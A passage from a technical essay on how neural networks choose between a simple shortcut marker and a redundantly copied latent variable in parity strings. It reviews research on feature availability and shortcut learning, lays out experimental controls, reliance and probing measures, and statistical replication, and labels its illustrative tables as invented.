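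In one setting that produced a bias, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the amplification of the core variable. Amplification grows with the square root of the number of copies, so that difference corresponds to 4,096 copies. These results therefore do not show that the eight copies in the string experiment would have a large effect. A much smaller difference was enough to produce a bias with images. In the test with a circle and a square, ResNet-18 favoured a less predictive circle when it covered four times as many pixels as the square.

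When trained on the same dataset, deeper networks had a stronger bias towards the available variable. Purely linear networks had little bias, but one hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it. When amplification was equal, networks relied more on a variable with little nesting than on one with more.

Hermann and colleagues explain the effect of nonlinearity with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training changes the outputs of a very wide network. They prove that, in two-layer networks, availability affects a ReLU network's sensitivity to the two variables but not a linear network's. The linear result is consistent with a linear model learning the eight copies eight times as fast, because the theorem concerns the function that training produces, and the copies changed only the speed of learning when S and Λ make independent errors.

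For the ReLU network, the bias favours the more available variable whenever

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂,

where a₁ is the larger amplification and μ is the distance of a variable's mean from zero. A variable that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04, and one that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28. The weaker variable therefore comes out ahead once its amplification is 1.24 times as large, which two copies already exceed. The result gives only the direction of the bias, and the proof assumes small variance and approximates the kernel with a quadratic. Even so, it implies that very few copies can tip a network towards a variable for reasons unrelated to the theorem on natural latents.

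The same factors matter in photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to tell water birds from land birds in pictures where the bird matched the label 99% of the time and the background matched it less often. Networks relied more on the bird when it was enlarged, or when the background had patches deleted, its colour removed or noise added. The background's predictivity was the same in each comparison, so only its availability could explain the change.

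### Fast learning and lasting influence

The variable a network learns first does not necessarily dominate after training ends. Lim and colleagues examined both learning speed and final influence in linear networks trained on clusters of examples. Most examples were in clusters that contained a shortcut, and few were in clusters that contradicted it. The network learned the shortcut directions faster because they had larger eigenvalues. These directions also kept a larger influence on the final output, provided that examples varied within each cluster.

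In the simplest case, the clusters' mean vectors are at right angles to one another. If a cluster contains a share π of the examples, its mean has length m, and the average variance within clusters is σ², the final weight on its direction has size

w = πm / (σ² + πm²).

Suppose m is 1, one cluster holds 45% of the examples and another holds 5%. With σ² = 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05, a ratio of about 6.5. With σ² = 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83, a ratio of about 1.2, so the larger cluster has only a small advantage.

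In this analysis, a shortcut has a large eigenvalue because it occurs in many examples, whereas extra copies repeat a variable within one example. Copies lengthen the mean vector, which raises the eigenvalue but can lower w. Lim and colleagues note as a limitation that learning speed therefore does not always predict a variable's influence on the trained network.

They also propose a measure of availability for real data. It compares a set of labels g with the network's kernel matrix K, whose entries give the kernel for every pair of examples:

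A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖).

Here ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. In the linear example with independent variables, A is 0.99 for the eight copies of Λ and 0.12 for S. Scaling each copy by 1/√8 makes both values 0.71. Lim and colleagues marked handwritten digits with a patch in one corner, and its availability rose as they enlarged it from one pixel to 7 × 7 pixels.

On photographs of birds and of faces, the labels that a ResNet-18 had learned had higher availability than the true labels. But Lim and colleagues found those labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so this evidence is less independent than the evidence from the patch test. They also report that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present. For parity strings, the measure is best used as a quick check before training, because a network's kernel changes as the network learns features.

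### The direction of a variable in the input

Where a variable appears can matter as much as how many times it appears. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024) showed this with two variables, one linear and one nonlinear, that each determined the class. The linear variable shifted each example slightly along one direction, and the nonlinear variable placed the two classes on circles of different radius in a plane.

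To rank directions, they measured how strongly an untrained network's output responds to small changes in its input. They averaged over random starting weights and random inputs to get the matrix

G = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ],

where ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes with each input number. For a direction u of length 1, uᵀGu is large if networks of that architecture respond strongly along u.

In one experiment, the circles stayed in a favourable plane while the linear variable was moved from favourable directions to unfavourable ones. When the linear variable's direction was favourable, the networks used only that variable and did no better than chance on the circles. As the direction became less favourable, the networks relied increasingly on the circles, so a network can learn a nonlinear variable in preference to a linear one.

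Convolutional networks and vision transformers learn more easily along some directions than others, but fully connected networks with random starting weights respond equally in all directions. In a related test, a fully connected network could learn a circular boundary in any plane, while ResNet-18 usually failed when the plane was chosen at random.

Movahedi and colleagues present the result as a limit on simplicity bias. It contradicts any account that ranks functions without regard to where their inputs are, but it is consistent with an account based on ease of learning, because an unfavourable direction makes the linear variable harder to learn. For the strings, one can check for this effect by comparing the entries of G for the marker's position with those for the chunks. If they differ widely, the architecture favours one variable before training starts.

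### From equally predictive cues to predicted preferences

Researchers have long suspected that ease of learning explains which cue a network uses. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) compared how many passes through the data a network needed to learn each cue. A high-level cue made of symbols took by far the longest, and networks given both kinds of cue favoured the low-level one. When the low-level part of the data contained false patterns, the networks used the high-level cue as well. A year later, *What shapes feature representations?* reported that networks usually preferred the cue that was easier to read from an untrained network. The other cue was sometimes harder to read after training than before.

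In 2021, Scimeca and colleagues generalised the comparison by training networks on data in which several cues indicated the class equally well. Fully connected networks, ResNets and vision transformers all preferred colour across ten random starts. When colour no longer indicated the class, the networks relied on size instead. On photographs of faces, they favoured ethnicity over gender and gender over age. But none of these three cues accounted for the networks' full accuracy, so the networks had probably learned another cue that nobody had labelled.

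This design controls for how predictive the cues are, but not for how easy they are to learn or how redundant they are. Agreement between architectures shows that the preference comes largely from the cues, but not which property of the cues causes it.

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) directly measured how easily a model learns each feature and used this to predict which feature it would prefer. They computed separate prequential code lengths for a target feature, which always gave the label, and a spurious feature, which usually occurred with the target. They then varied the number of training examples that contained the spurious feature without the target, since these examples are evidence against relying on the spurious feature.

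The first test used sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2, which had a code length of about 400 bits. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, which was about as easy to learn, a small recurrent network learned the correct rule from 200 counterexamples among 200,000 examples. When the target feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which had a code length of about 398,000 bits, the network failed to learn the rule even when a large share of the examples were counterexamples.

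The second test used 20 pairs of grammatical and superficial features in English sentences. For each pair, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of counterexamples with which a pretrained language model nearly always used the grammatical feature. They compared this share with the superficial feature's code length divided by the grammatical feature's. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, so models tended to need a smaller share of counterexamples when the grammatical feature was relatively easy to extract. For most models, this ratio predicted behaviour better than the code length of either feature alone.

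*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the approach to training by reward. It used spurious features whose code lengths ranged from about a fifth to more than five times those of the target features. In 2026, Marty and colleagues also predicted switch points from measurements of each clue alone. Lovering and colleagues noted that they had not shown that extractability causes the preference. An experiment that changes how easily a variable is learned, while keeping its meaning and predictivity fixed, would provide stronger evidence.

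### A control procedure for the strings

A learned-alone curve plots performance against training steps or examples when only one of the two variables carries information about the target. The other variable stays in the input because deleting it would change the input's size. The procedure has five steps.

1. To measure the latent alone, give each training example the value of S from another example chosen at random.
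2. To measure the shortcut alone, replace all eight chunks with those of another example, as a block. Moving the chunks separately would destroy their agreement with one another.
3. Match the two curves, or measure them at every setting in a grid of copy numbers and complexities.
4. Train new networks on both variables, with the same architecture, optimiser and number of steps.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with the variables in other positions and with other architectures.

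The input's norm, the input's size and the number of units in the network have to stay constant as the copy number changes. Coding every bit as +1 or −1 gives all inputs the same norm, and filling unused chunks with decoys that encode unrelated hidden bits keeps the input the same size. The network also needs enough units to learn the hardest version of the latent when the shortcut is absent. Otherwise it may rely on the shortcut only because it is too small to learn the latent.

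S and Λ need to be equally predictive in the actual training set, not just on average. In the first test by Lovering and colleagues, a counterexample rate of 0.1% was enough to determine which of two equally easy features the model used. In 10,000 examples from the recipe, S and Λ disagree in about 1,800, and by chance one will typically be correct in about 920 of these and the other in about 880. Fixing the same number of errors for each variable in advance removes this difference.

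The variables also need to be equally predictive from the first training step. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) found that a texture that was highly predictive early in training often led networks to rely on it later. Blurring or otherwise degrading the images did not reliably help while the texture still indicated the label. Making the texture less predictive at the start reduced or delayed the reliance, but further training on shortcut-rich data quickly undid the benefit.

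Training on the latent first is simpler and removes the shortcut's head start, but it may not be an adequate control. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tried it with almost the same pair of functions in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. Their fully connected network received 32 bits and had separate outputs for one copied bit and for the parity of four others. It learned both perfectly, but the copied bit accounted for much more of the variation in the layer before the output.

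Training on the parity first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared only when the analysis also counted every pattern of the four parity bits, because a network can represent the components of a parity in many ways. *Representation biases* (2025) also concludes that learning order explains only part of the difference. Reversing the order is therefore a useful extra condition, but it does not remove every difference between the variables.

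Position matters for outputs as well as inputs. Lampinen and colleagues found that transformers represent a feature more strongly when it comes earlier in the output sequence, so an experiment with extra targets should vary their order. They also found that interactions between architecture, optimiser and task can weaken or even reverse a bias, which is a reason to test at least a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer.

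### What matching costs

The simplest way to match the curves is to make the marker fainter, such as by writing it as ±0.1 instead of ±1. This slows learning without changing the marker's Fourier degree. But the curves will still have different shapes. Accuracy on a faint marker starts to improve almost at once, while accuracy on a parity stays near chance for a long time and then rises suddenly. Two variables can therefore reach 85% accuracy at the same time even though accuracy on one started to improve much earlier.

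Using a single parity chunk as the shortcut gives both curves a similar shape. The experimenter can then adjust the difficulty by fixing some of the random bits in a chunk at +1. This shortens the search for the relevant bits but leaves the input's size and norm unchanged.

Even when two variables take the same average time to learn, one can be learned first more often. Suppose the latent always takes 10,000 steps to learn, and the shortcut's time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10,000 steps. The shortcut is faster in 63% of runs, so a network that kept whichever variable it learned first would choose the shortcut 63% of the time. A better baseline comes from pairing every run where the shortcut is learned alone with every run where the latent is learned alone, and counting how often each is faster. If the baseline is 50%, reliably detecting a true preference of 60% takes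 about 200 contests.

The more serious problem is that matching changes what the experiment tests. If simplicity is defined as ease of learning, simplicity bias predicts no preference between the variables once their learning curves are equal. A consistent preference for the latent would then be evidence that redundancy has an effect of its own. But it would not show that this effect is strong enough to overcome a shortcut that is much easier to learn, as the marker is in the original strings. No preference would be evidence against a separate effect of redundancy, but would leave simplicity bias untested.

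A faint marker still has Fourier degree 1, so an account based on degree predicts that the network will use it, while an account based on learning speed predicts a tie. The experimenter has to decide which account to test before choosing how to match the variables.

### How many copies offset one step of complexity

Experimenters can keep the differences in difficulty and measure their effects with a grid of conditions. Suppose the input has nine chunks of twenty bits. One chunk holds the shortcut, a parity of two bits. The latent is a parity of two, four or six bits, and one, two, four or eight of the other chunks encode it. Any remaining chunks are decoys. Each combination of parity size and number of encoding chunks is one cell of the grid.

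The table gives invented results, as the share of conflict examples on which networks follow the latent:

| Copies of the latent | Two relevant bits | Four relevant bits | Six relevant bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 18% |
| 4 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| 8 | 82% | 62% | 38% |

One copy of a two-bit latent is the same kind of variable as the shortcut, so the first cell should be 50%. Any other value would point to an effect of position or an error in the data. Four copies of a four-bit latent also give 50%, so in this example four times as many copies make up for two more relevant bits.

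An experimenter can estimate this exchange rate from the whole grid by fitting

ln(r / (1 − r)) = b₀ + b₁ log₂ n − b₂ c.

Here, r is the share of answers that follow the latent, n is the copy number, and c is the number of complexity steps, from 0 for two relevant bits to 2 for six. The exchange rate is 2^(b₂/b₁), which is 4 for the table's values of b₁ = 0.5 and b₂ = 1.

The accounts imply very different exchange rates between copies and relevant bits. On the parameter-space account, extra copies multiply the number of rules that use the latent, and extra relevant bits make each rule longer. There are 190 ways to choose two positions out of twenty, 4,845 to choose four and 38,760 to choose six. By this rough count, offsetting an increase from two relevant bits to four should take about 25 times as many copies, and offsetting an increase from four to six should take 8 times as many.

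An account based on the leap implies a far higher rate. Under the conjecture of Abbe and colleagues, adding two relevant bits multiplies the training time by about the square of the input size, or 32,400 for 180 bits. Even if copies shortened the search in proportion to their number, no practical number of chunks could offset that increase. The natural-latent account predicts a jump between one copy and two and little change afterwards, so the rate would not be constant, and the experimenter should also fit a separate value for each copy number.

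So far the grid does not show why copies help. To find out, one can add the learned-alone times T to the formula:

ln(r / (1 − r)) = b₀ + b₁ log₂ n − b₂ c − b₃ log₂(T_Λ / T_S).

If copies help only by making the latent faster to learn, b₁ should fall to about zero once the formula includes this term. If b₁ stays clearly above zero, copies have some effect that the learned-alone times do not capture. T must also vary for reasons other than n and c, because otherwise the formula cannot separate its effect from theirs. Setting different numbers of random bits to +1 creates this variation.

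This adjustment has two weaknesses. First, errors in the measured times make b₃ too small and leave part of its effect in b₁, where it looks like a preference for redundancy. Averaging over many learned-alone runs reduces this error. Second, a variable's learning time may change when the other variable is present. Qiu and colleagues measured how long a two-layer network took to learn a core parity with and without a spurious parity that usually agreed with it. The spurious parity slowed learning even when it was nearly as complex as the core one. An experimenter can check for this by recording when each variable first affects the answers in the contest and comparing those times with the learned-alone times.

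## Measuring what was learned and reading the result

A trained network can copy the marker S into every answer and still compute the latent Λ somewhere in its hidden layers. Most simplicity-bias experiments would miss this, because they test which variable the output depends on. The natural-latent account is mainly about which variables a network represents. Experiments therefore need to measure separately which variables a network uses and which it represents, since the same network may fit the simplicity-bias account on use and the natural-latent account on representation.

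### Which variable drives the answers

The most direct way to test what the network uses is to give it conflict examples. About 18% of the recipe's strings are conflict examples, but an experimenter can also make them by writing four versions of each test string, one for every combination of S and Λ. Rewriting the first bit changes S, and flipping one relevant bit in every chunk changes Λ, while the rest of the string stays the same. This makes S and Λ independent across the test set, although they are correlated in training.

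On conflict examples, the experimenter should compare the network's answers with S and Λ rather than with the label. When S and Λ are equally accurate, each matches the label in half of the naturally occurring conflicts, so the network's accuracy is about 50% whichever variable it follows.

Hermann and colleagues turn such comparisons into a reliance score. For n test strings, with the answers ŷ and both variables coded as +1 or −1, the score is

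reliance = (|Σ ŷᵢSᵢ| − |Σ ŷᵢΛᵢ|) / n.

It is +1 for a network that always follows S and −1 for one that always follows Λ. (Their own formula has an extra factor of 2, which gives the same range for answers of 0 and 1.)

Suppose 100 strings yield 400 versions, 200 of which are conflict examples. A network gives the shared answer whenever S and Λ agree, and follows S in 150 of the conflicts and Λ in the other 50. Its answers match S in 350 cases and differ in 50, so the first sum is 300. They match Λ in 250 cases and differ in 150, so the second sum is 100. The reliance score is (300 − 100)/400, or 0.5.

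Hermann and colleagues then subtract the score of the ideal, or Bayes-optimal, predictor:

bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal predictor.

If the optimal predictor for the recipe settles conflicts by a coin flip, its expected score is 0, and the network's bias is 0.5.

When both variables are binary, this correction is too sensitive to small differences in accuracy. If S were right 89% of the time and Λ 90%, the optimal predictor would give Λ's answer in every conflict and score −1. That one-point difference would raise the same network's bias to 1.5. Replacing each answer with 2q − 1, where q is the probability the predictor gives to label 1, solves the problem. The optimal predictor gives Λ's answer a probability of only about 53% when the variables conflict, so its score becomes −0.05.

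Another test of use is to shuffle S, or all eight chunks as a block, across the test strings and measure accuracy, much as Shah and colleagues did with their slabs. For a network whose answers depend only on S and Λ, and that follows S in a share q of conflicts, shuffling S lowers accuracy from 90% to

90% − 40% × q.

The network in the example would fall to 60% when S is shuffled and to 80% when the chunks are shuffled. The two tests should therefore agree. If they don't, the answers also depend on something else, such as memorised strings.

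The two kinds of test have led to opposite conclusions on photographs. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another and found that image classifiers usually followed the texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects that such a test measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, and that the network may depend on other cues in ordinary pictures. The paper also points out that the texture covered the background as well as the object, so it appeared in more of the picture than the shape did.

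They removed one cue at a time instead. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. They concluded that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply that a larger loss of accuracy may only mean that the experimenter removed more useful information. They estimated how much was removed by measuring how well a fixed set of hand-designed image features still separated the categories. When the estimated amounts were equal, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring texture than from distorting shape. But the researchers also replaced the shuffled grid with a smooth distortion, so matching the amounts may not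 explain the whole reversal.

The recipe avoids this dispute because S and Λ each give 0.531 bits of information about the label, and shuffling either one removes the same amount.

Training conditions can also change the score. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026), networks trained to classify coloured digits picked up colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. Smaller training batches reduced the bias towards colour, while random noise in the pictures increased it. The experimenter should therefore keep batch size and noise fixed while varying the copy number, and record reliance throughout training instead of only at the end.

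Li and colleagues measure bias with pairs of inputs. Some pairs differ in the shortcut but share the other feature, and the rest share the shortcut but differ in the other feature. The bias is high if the network's answers usually change with the shortcut and rarely with the other feature. On the strings, this comparison gives nearly the same information as the reliance score.

### One chunk or several

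A network that uses Λ may read it from one chunk or pool several. To find out which, the experimenter can replace one chunk with fresh coin flips, then four, then all eight, choosing the chunks at random for each test string. A replaced chunk still encodes the original Λ half the time by chance. S should also be set by a coin flip, so that it gives no clue to the original value of Λ.

The rules a network might have learned imply different results:

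| What the network does | Answers that change: one chunk replaced | Four replaced | All eight replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies S | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reads one fixed chunk | 6% | 25% | 50% |
| Takes a majority vote of three fixed chunks | 0% | 14% | 50% |
| Takes a majority vote of all eight | 0% | 3% | 50% |

Replacing all eight chunks shows whether the network uses them at all. Replacing four separates the rules most clearly. If a network reads only one chunk, that chunk is replaced half the time and the replacement is wrong half the time, so the error rate is 25%. A network that takes a majority vote of all eight can err only if all four replacements are wrong, which has a probability of 1/16. The vote is then tied, and the tie goes the wrong way half the time, so the error rate is 1/32, or about 3%.

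Replacing only one chunk at a time would be misleading. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the problem with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken it, so taking away one rock changes nothing, and someone using a simple test would conclude that neither rock was a cause. Likewise, in a network that takes a majority vote of eight chunks, replacing any one chunk has no effect.

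Mueller recommends intervening on combinations of parts, and restoring parts as well as removing them. For example, the experimenter can replace all eight chunks, then restore the originals one at a time. If the network uses only one chunk, restoring that chunk recovers all the original answers, and restoring any other has no effect. If the network takes a vote across all eight, restoring any single chunk raises agreement with the original answers from 50% to about 64%.

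Some networks also contain backups that become active only when the usual route fails. Mueller describes examples in language models, where removing one component made another take over its work. If a single chunk matters, testing the other seven again while it stays scrambled can reveal such a backup. It also helps to record the network's confidence, because the effects of components often add up, so losing one chunk of eight may lower confidence without changing any answer.

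The same reasoning applies to S and Λ. If a network could use either variable, blanking out either S or the chunks alone would leave accuracy at 90%, as though the network used neither. Shuffling avoids this problem because a shuffled variable often points to the wrong answer.

The chunk test also gives evidence about why a network uses the latent. A network that reads only one chunk would fit the parameter-space account, while one that pools several chunks would fit the argument from robustness.

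### Looking for the latent inside the network

An experimenter can test whether a network represents Λ by training a linear probe to predict Λ from the activity of a hidden layer. The result would be hard to interpret on ordinary test strings because S equals Λ in 82% of them, so a probe could score 82% on a network that has copied S and ignored the chunks. The probe would score 50% on that network if the four-version test set were used instead.

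The probe also needs an untrained network as a baseline. Lampinen and colleagues found that a probe could read a copied input bit from the layer before the output with at least 98% accuracy before any training, so we can't tell from a high score for S what training did. The parity in a chunk is much harder to read from random weights, but a wide untrained layer may still contain part of it. Comparison with an untrained network would show how much of the 65% accuracy Yunis obtained on little-used photographs came from training.

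Another control is to train a probe for the parity of four bits that play no role in the data. If this probe scores as well as the probe for Λ, the probes have probably computed the parities themselves.

A network could get a good score without having one shared variable, because it might compute eight separate parities and never combine them. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a network uses a feature only if it gives inputs that share the feature a common representation and that representation influences the output.

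To test for a common representation, the experimenter can train the probe on strings in which only the first chunk carries Λ and the others carry unrelated bits, then test it on strings in which only the fifth chunk carries Λ. If the probe still works, the two chunks feed a common representation. A failure is harder to interpret, because all chunks carry the same Λ in the network's training data and the network may respond oddly when they don't.

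A low probe score is also inconclusive, because a layer may hold Λ in a form that only a nonlinear probe can detect. *Representation biases* gives the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Such a system uses information that no linear probe could read. Ordinary networks are unlikely to work this way, since the technique is too slow for many practical purposes.

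### Why variance is a poor score

It is tempting to measure how strongly a network represents a variable by how much of its internal activity that variable accounts for. The standard quantity is the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − E‖φ(x) − w f(x)‖² / E‖φ(x)‖².

Here φ(x) is a layer's activity for input x minus its average activity, f(x) is the variable's value (coded as +1 or −1), and w is the vector that gives the best fit. An R² of 0.5 means that the variable accounts for half of the variation in the layer's activity.

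An experiment by Lampinen and colleagues shows why this measure can mislead. They trained networks to output both a copied bit and a four-bit parity. The two features were independent, each determined one output, and the networks learned both perfectly.

In the layer before the outputs, the copied bit nevertheless explained more than 50% of the variance, while the parity explained only about 5%. The networks learned the copied bit almost immediately, but its share of the variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while they were improving on the parity.

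Part of this gap comes from learning order, and the rest comes from the many ways to compute a parity. For two bits X and Y, a network can check whether either is 1 and rule out the case where both are. It can also check separately for the case where only X is 1 and the case where only Y is 1. Each method produces different intermediate results in the hidden layer, and these are not the parity itself.

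Counting all sixteen patterns of the four relevant bits closed the gap only for networks trained on the parity first. In some of those cases, the parity's inputs explained slightly more than the copied bit did. A large gap remained after simultaneous training.

The gap was larger in deeper networks and hardly depended on their width. There were exceptions to it. When the researchers combined the Adam optimiser with moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, fully trained networks slightly favoured the harder feature. In ResNets trained to report an object's colour, texture and shape, shape accounted for the most variance, although the networks learned it most slowly.

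One variable can account for much more of the variance in a hidden layer than another without having more effect on the output. Suppose one hidden unit holds S as +3 or −3 and another holds Λ as +1 or −1. S accounts for 90% of the variance and Λ for 10%, but a probe can decode both perfectly. If the next layer gives the second unit three times the weight of the first, both variables have the same effect on the output.

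Variance would be a particularly poor measure for studying copy number. A network that decoded eight chunks into eight separate units would have eight times as much variance due to Λ as a network that decoded one, even if its output used only one of those units. Because S and Λ are correlated on ordinary test strings, Λ would also appear to explain 41% of the variance of a unit that copied S exactly.

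Variance still matters, however. Lampinen and colleagues froze some of their trained networks and trained new classifiers on the hidden activity, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When the features were only weakly predictive, the classifiers relied on both equally. As the features became more predictive, the classifiers relied increasingly on the copied bit. So even when a network has learned both variables, classifiers trained on its activity may rely more on the simpler one.

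The problem extends to comparisons between networks. *Representation biases* reports that a network trained on an easy and a hard feature can look almost identical to one trained on the easy feature alone. Networks trained on the same hard features sometimes looked more like networks trained on easier features than like each other. Some of the apparent convergence between models may therefore come from simple features that dominate every model's activity. The paper also allows for the more optimistic explanation that learning and efficient computation limit which representations are possible.

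### Changing the internal activity

A probe can find information that the rest of the network ignores. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* includes a short proof that a later layer can map two groups of inputs to the same output even when they are perfectly separable in an earlier layer. To find out whether the network uses Λ, the experimenter has to change the network's activity and observe its answer.

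The method that Lampinen and colleagues used has three steps, which carry over to the strings:

1. Average a layer's activity over test strings where Λ is 1, do the same for strings where Λ is 0, and subtract one average from the other.
2. Add this difference to the activity for a string where Λ is 0, or subtract it where Λ is 1, and let the later layers run as usual.
3. Record how the answer changes.

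In the experiment, a large enough shift along the parity direction reversed every parity answer and left the copied-bit answers unchanged. Shifting along the copied-bit direction reversed the copied-bit answers and left the parity answers unchanged. The parity answers began to change at a much smaller shift, as expected for a feature that accounts for less of the variance. The parity direction therefore controlled the parity answers completely despite its small share of the variance.

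In the contest, S and Λ share one output, so a change to Λ may alter the network's confidence without reversing its answer. When S and Λ agree, the optimal predictor assigns the label a probability of about 98.8%. If the experimenter reverses Λ internally, that probability should drop to 50%. The output of a network that only copies S should not change. Recording probabilities reveals partial use of Λ that a count of reversed answers would miss.

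Interventions can miss a weak signal that matters, because researchers usually choose which direction to change by looking for strong signals first. A very large change can also overwhelm other routes to the answer and make one route look like the only one. It is safer to start with a change equal to the average difference that occurs naturally, and to repeat the test with S set to each value.

### Reading the pattern across copies and complexity

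The accounts differ most clearly in how reliance on Λ changes with copy number, so the main result is the pattern across the whole grid of conditions. The percentages below are invented and show the share of conflict examples on which networks follow Λ with one, two, four and eight copies.

| Outcome | Illustration | What it supports | What it leaves undecided | Which account could absorb it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
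| No effect of copies after controls | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | Simplicity bias | Whether networks represent Λ | Natural latents, if the claim covers only broadly trained networks |
| Jump from one copy to two | 20%, 60%, 60%, 60% | A preference for redundancy in the theorem's sense | Whether the second copy tipped a race between the variables | Ease of learning |
| Graded rise | 20%, 33%, 50%, 67% | Ease of learning, or the parameter-space account | Whether copies do anything beyond speeding up learning | Natural latents, through the robustness argument |
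| Λ represented but not used | 0% throughout, with a high probe score | Simplicity bias for use, natural latents for representation | Whether the representation has any function | Both |

A flat result is informative only if networks sometimes use the latent. If they follow S in every condition, the latent may be so hard to learn that no realistic number of copies could help. The experimenter should therefore look for a flat line at a level of complexity where reliance on the latent is well above 0% and below 100%. Dataset size also matters, because a flat line at one size could lie entirely on one side of the kind of switch point Marty and colleagues predict.

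A jump in preference for Λ between one copy and two would be the most striking result for the natural-latent account, but differences in learning speed could produce it too. Suppose a network keeps whichever variable it learns first. It always learns S in 9,000 steps. It learns Λ in 12,000 steps from one copy, and each doubling of the copies cuts that time by a third. With two copies it learns Λ in only 8,000 steps, so its preference switches completely from S to Λ.

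Changing the complexity of the latent separates these explanations. If a harder latent takes 24,000 steps to learn from one copy, it takes about 10,700 from four and 7,100 from eight, so in a race the jump moves to between four and eight copies. If redundancy in the theorem's sense is the cause, the jump should stay between one and two copies, however hard the chunks are to decode.

A graded rise is the most likely outcome, given previous work. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* examined pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. The experimenters turned the textured background white and then gradually restored it, and the networks' preference for texture rose linearly with the strength of the background. An account based on availability explains this without natural latents.

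The shape of the rise can still narrow the possibilities. Under the parameter-space account, the odds of following Λ should double each time the number of copies doubles, and at the same rate for easy and hard latents. The odds in the table fit this doubling exactly, rising from 1:4 to 1:2, 1:1 and 2:1. Including the learned-alone times in the analysis helps to show whether copies do anything beyond speeding up learning.

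If networks represent Λ without using it, the interpretation depends on what counts as representation. Lampinen and colleagues count any part of the activity that is predictable from the variable's value. *Representation biases* uses a stricter standard, which requires that the information be reliably decodable and that changing it alter behaviour in the expected way. A network with one output cannot meet this standard for a variable that never affects that output. An advocate of natural latents who accepts the stricter standard therefore has to predict that networks use Λ as well as represent it.

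A network may also fail to learn the weaker kind of representation. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies data in which the label is the parity of two bits and a linear shortcut is also present. At the sample size it considers, stochastic gradient descent does not learn the parity. A network that copies the marker may likewise never compute Λ.

If a probe finds Λ, the experimenter can train a second group of networks on a label that depends only on S, with Λ set by a separate coin flip. If the probe reads Λ equally well from these networks, then either the chunks' agreement with one another or the architecture alone is enough to make the networks represent Λ, and the untrained baseline can help to tell which. If the probe succeeds only in the original networks, they learned Λ because it helped to predict the label.

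### Why training runs are the unit of replication

Testing a network on thousands of strings measures that network precisely, but it provides little evidence about what another network would learn from a different random start. The claims at issue are about what training tends to produce, so each training run counts as one observation.

Suppose an experimenter trains ten networks and tests each on 2,000 conflict examples. Six networks follow Λ on 98% of the examples, and the other four follow it on 2%, so the average across all ten is 59.6%. Treating the 20,000 answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 58.9% to 60.3%, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a preference for the latent.

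The relevant evidence is that six of the ten networks chose Λ. Ten tosses of a fair coin give six or more heads 38% of the time. The interval calculated from the ten run averages is about 24% to 95%. Testing each network on ten times as many strings would leave this interval almost unchanged, although it would make the interval calculated from individual strings about a third as wide.

Overall averages also hide how the networks differ. If ten networks each followed Λ on about 60% of conflict examples, their overall average would be nearly the same as if six always followed Λ and four never did, but each network would have learned a mixture of the two variables. Their run averages would lie close together, so ten runs could be enough. A gradual rise across copy numbers is ambiguous in the same way, because each network might rely on Λ a little more, or more networks might switch to it completely.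 Plotting every run separately shows which happened.

Hermann and colleagues calculate the bias of each trained network and then average over ten runs, which is the right procedure. For the strings, every run should use new starting weights, new training data and a new choice of relevant positions in the chunks. Otherwise the result may depend on one unusually easy or difficult set of positions.

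The number of runs needed depends on how much the networks vary. If each network uses only one variable, and the share using Λ rises from 38% with two copies to 62% with eight, an experimenter needs about 64 runs at each copy number for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.
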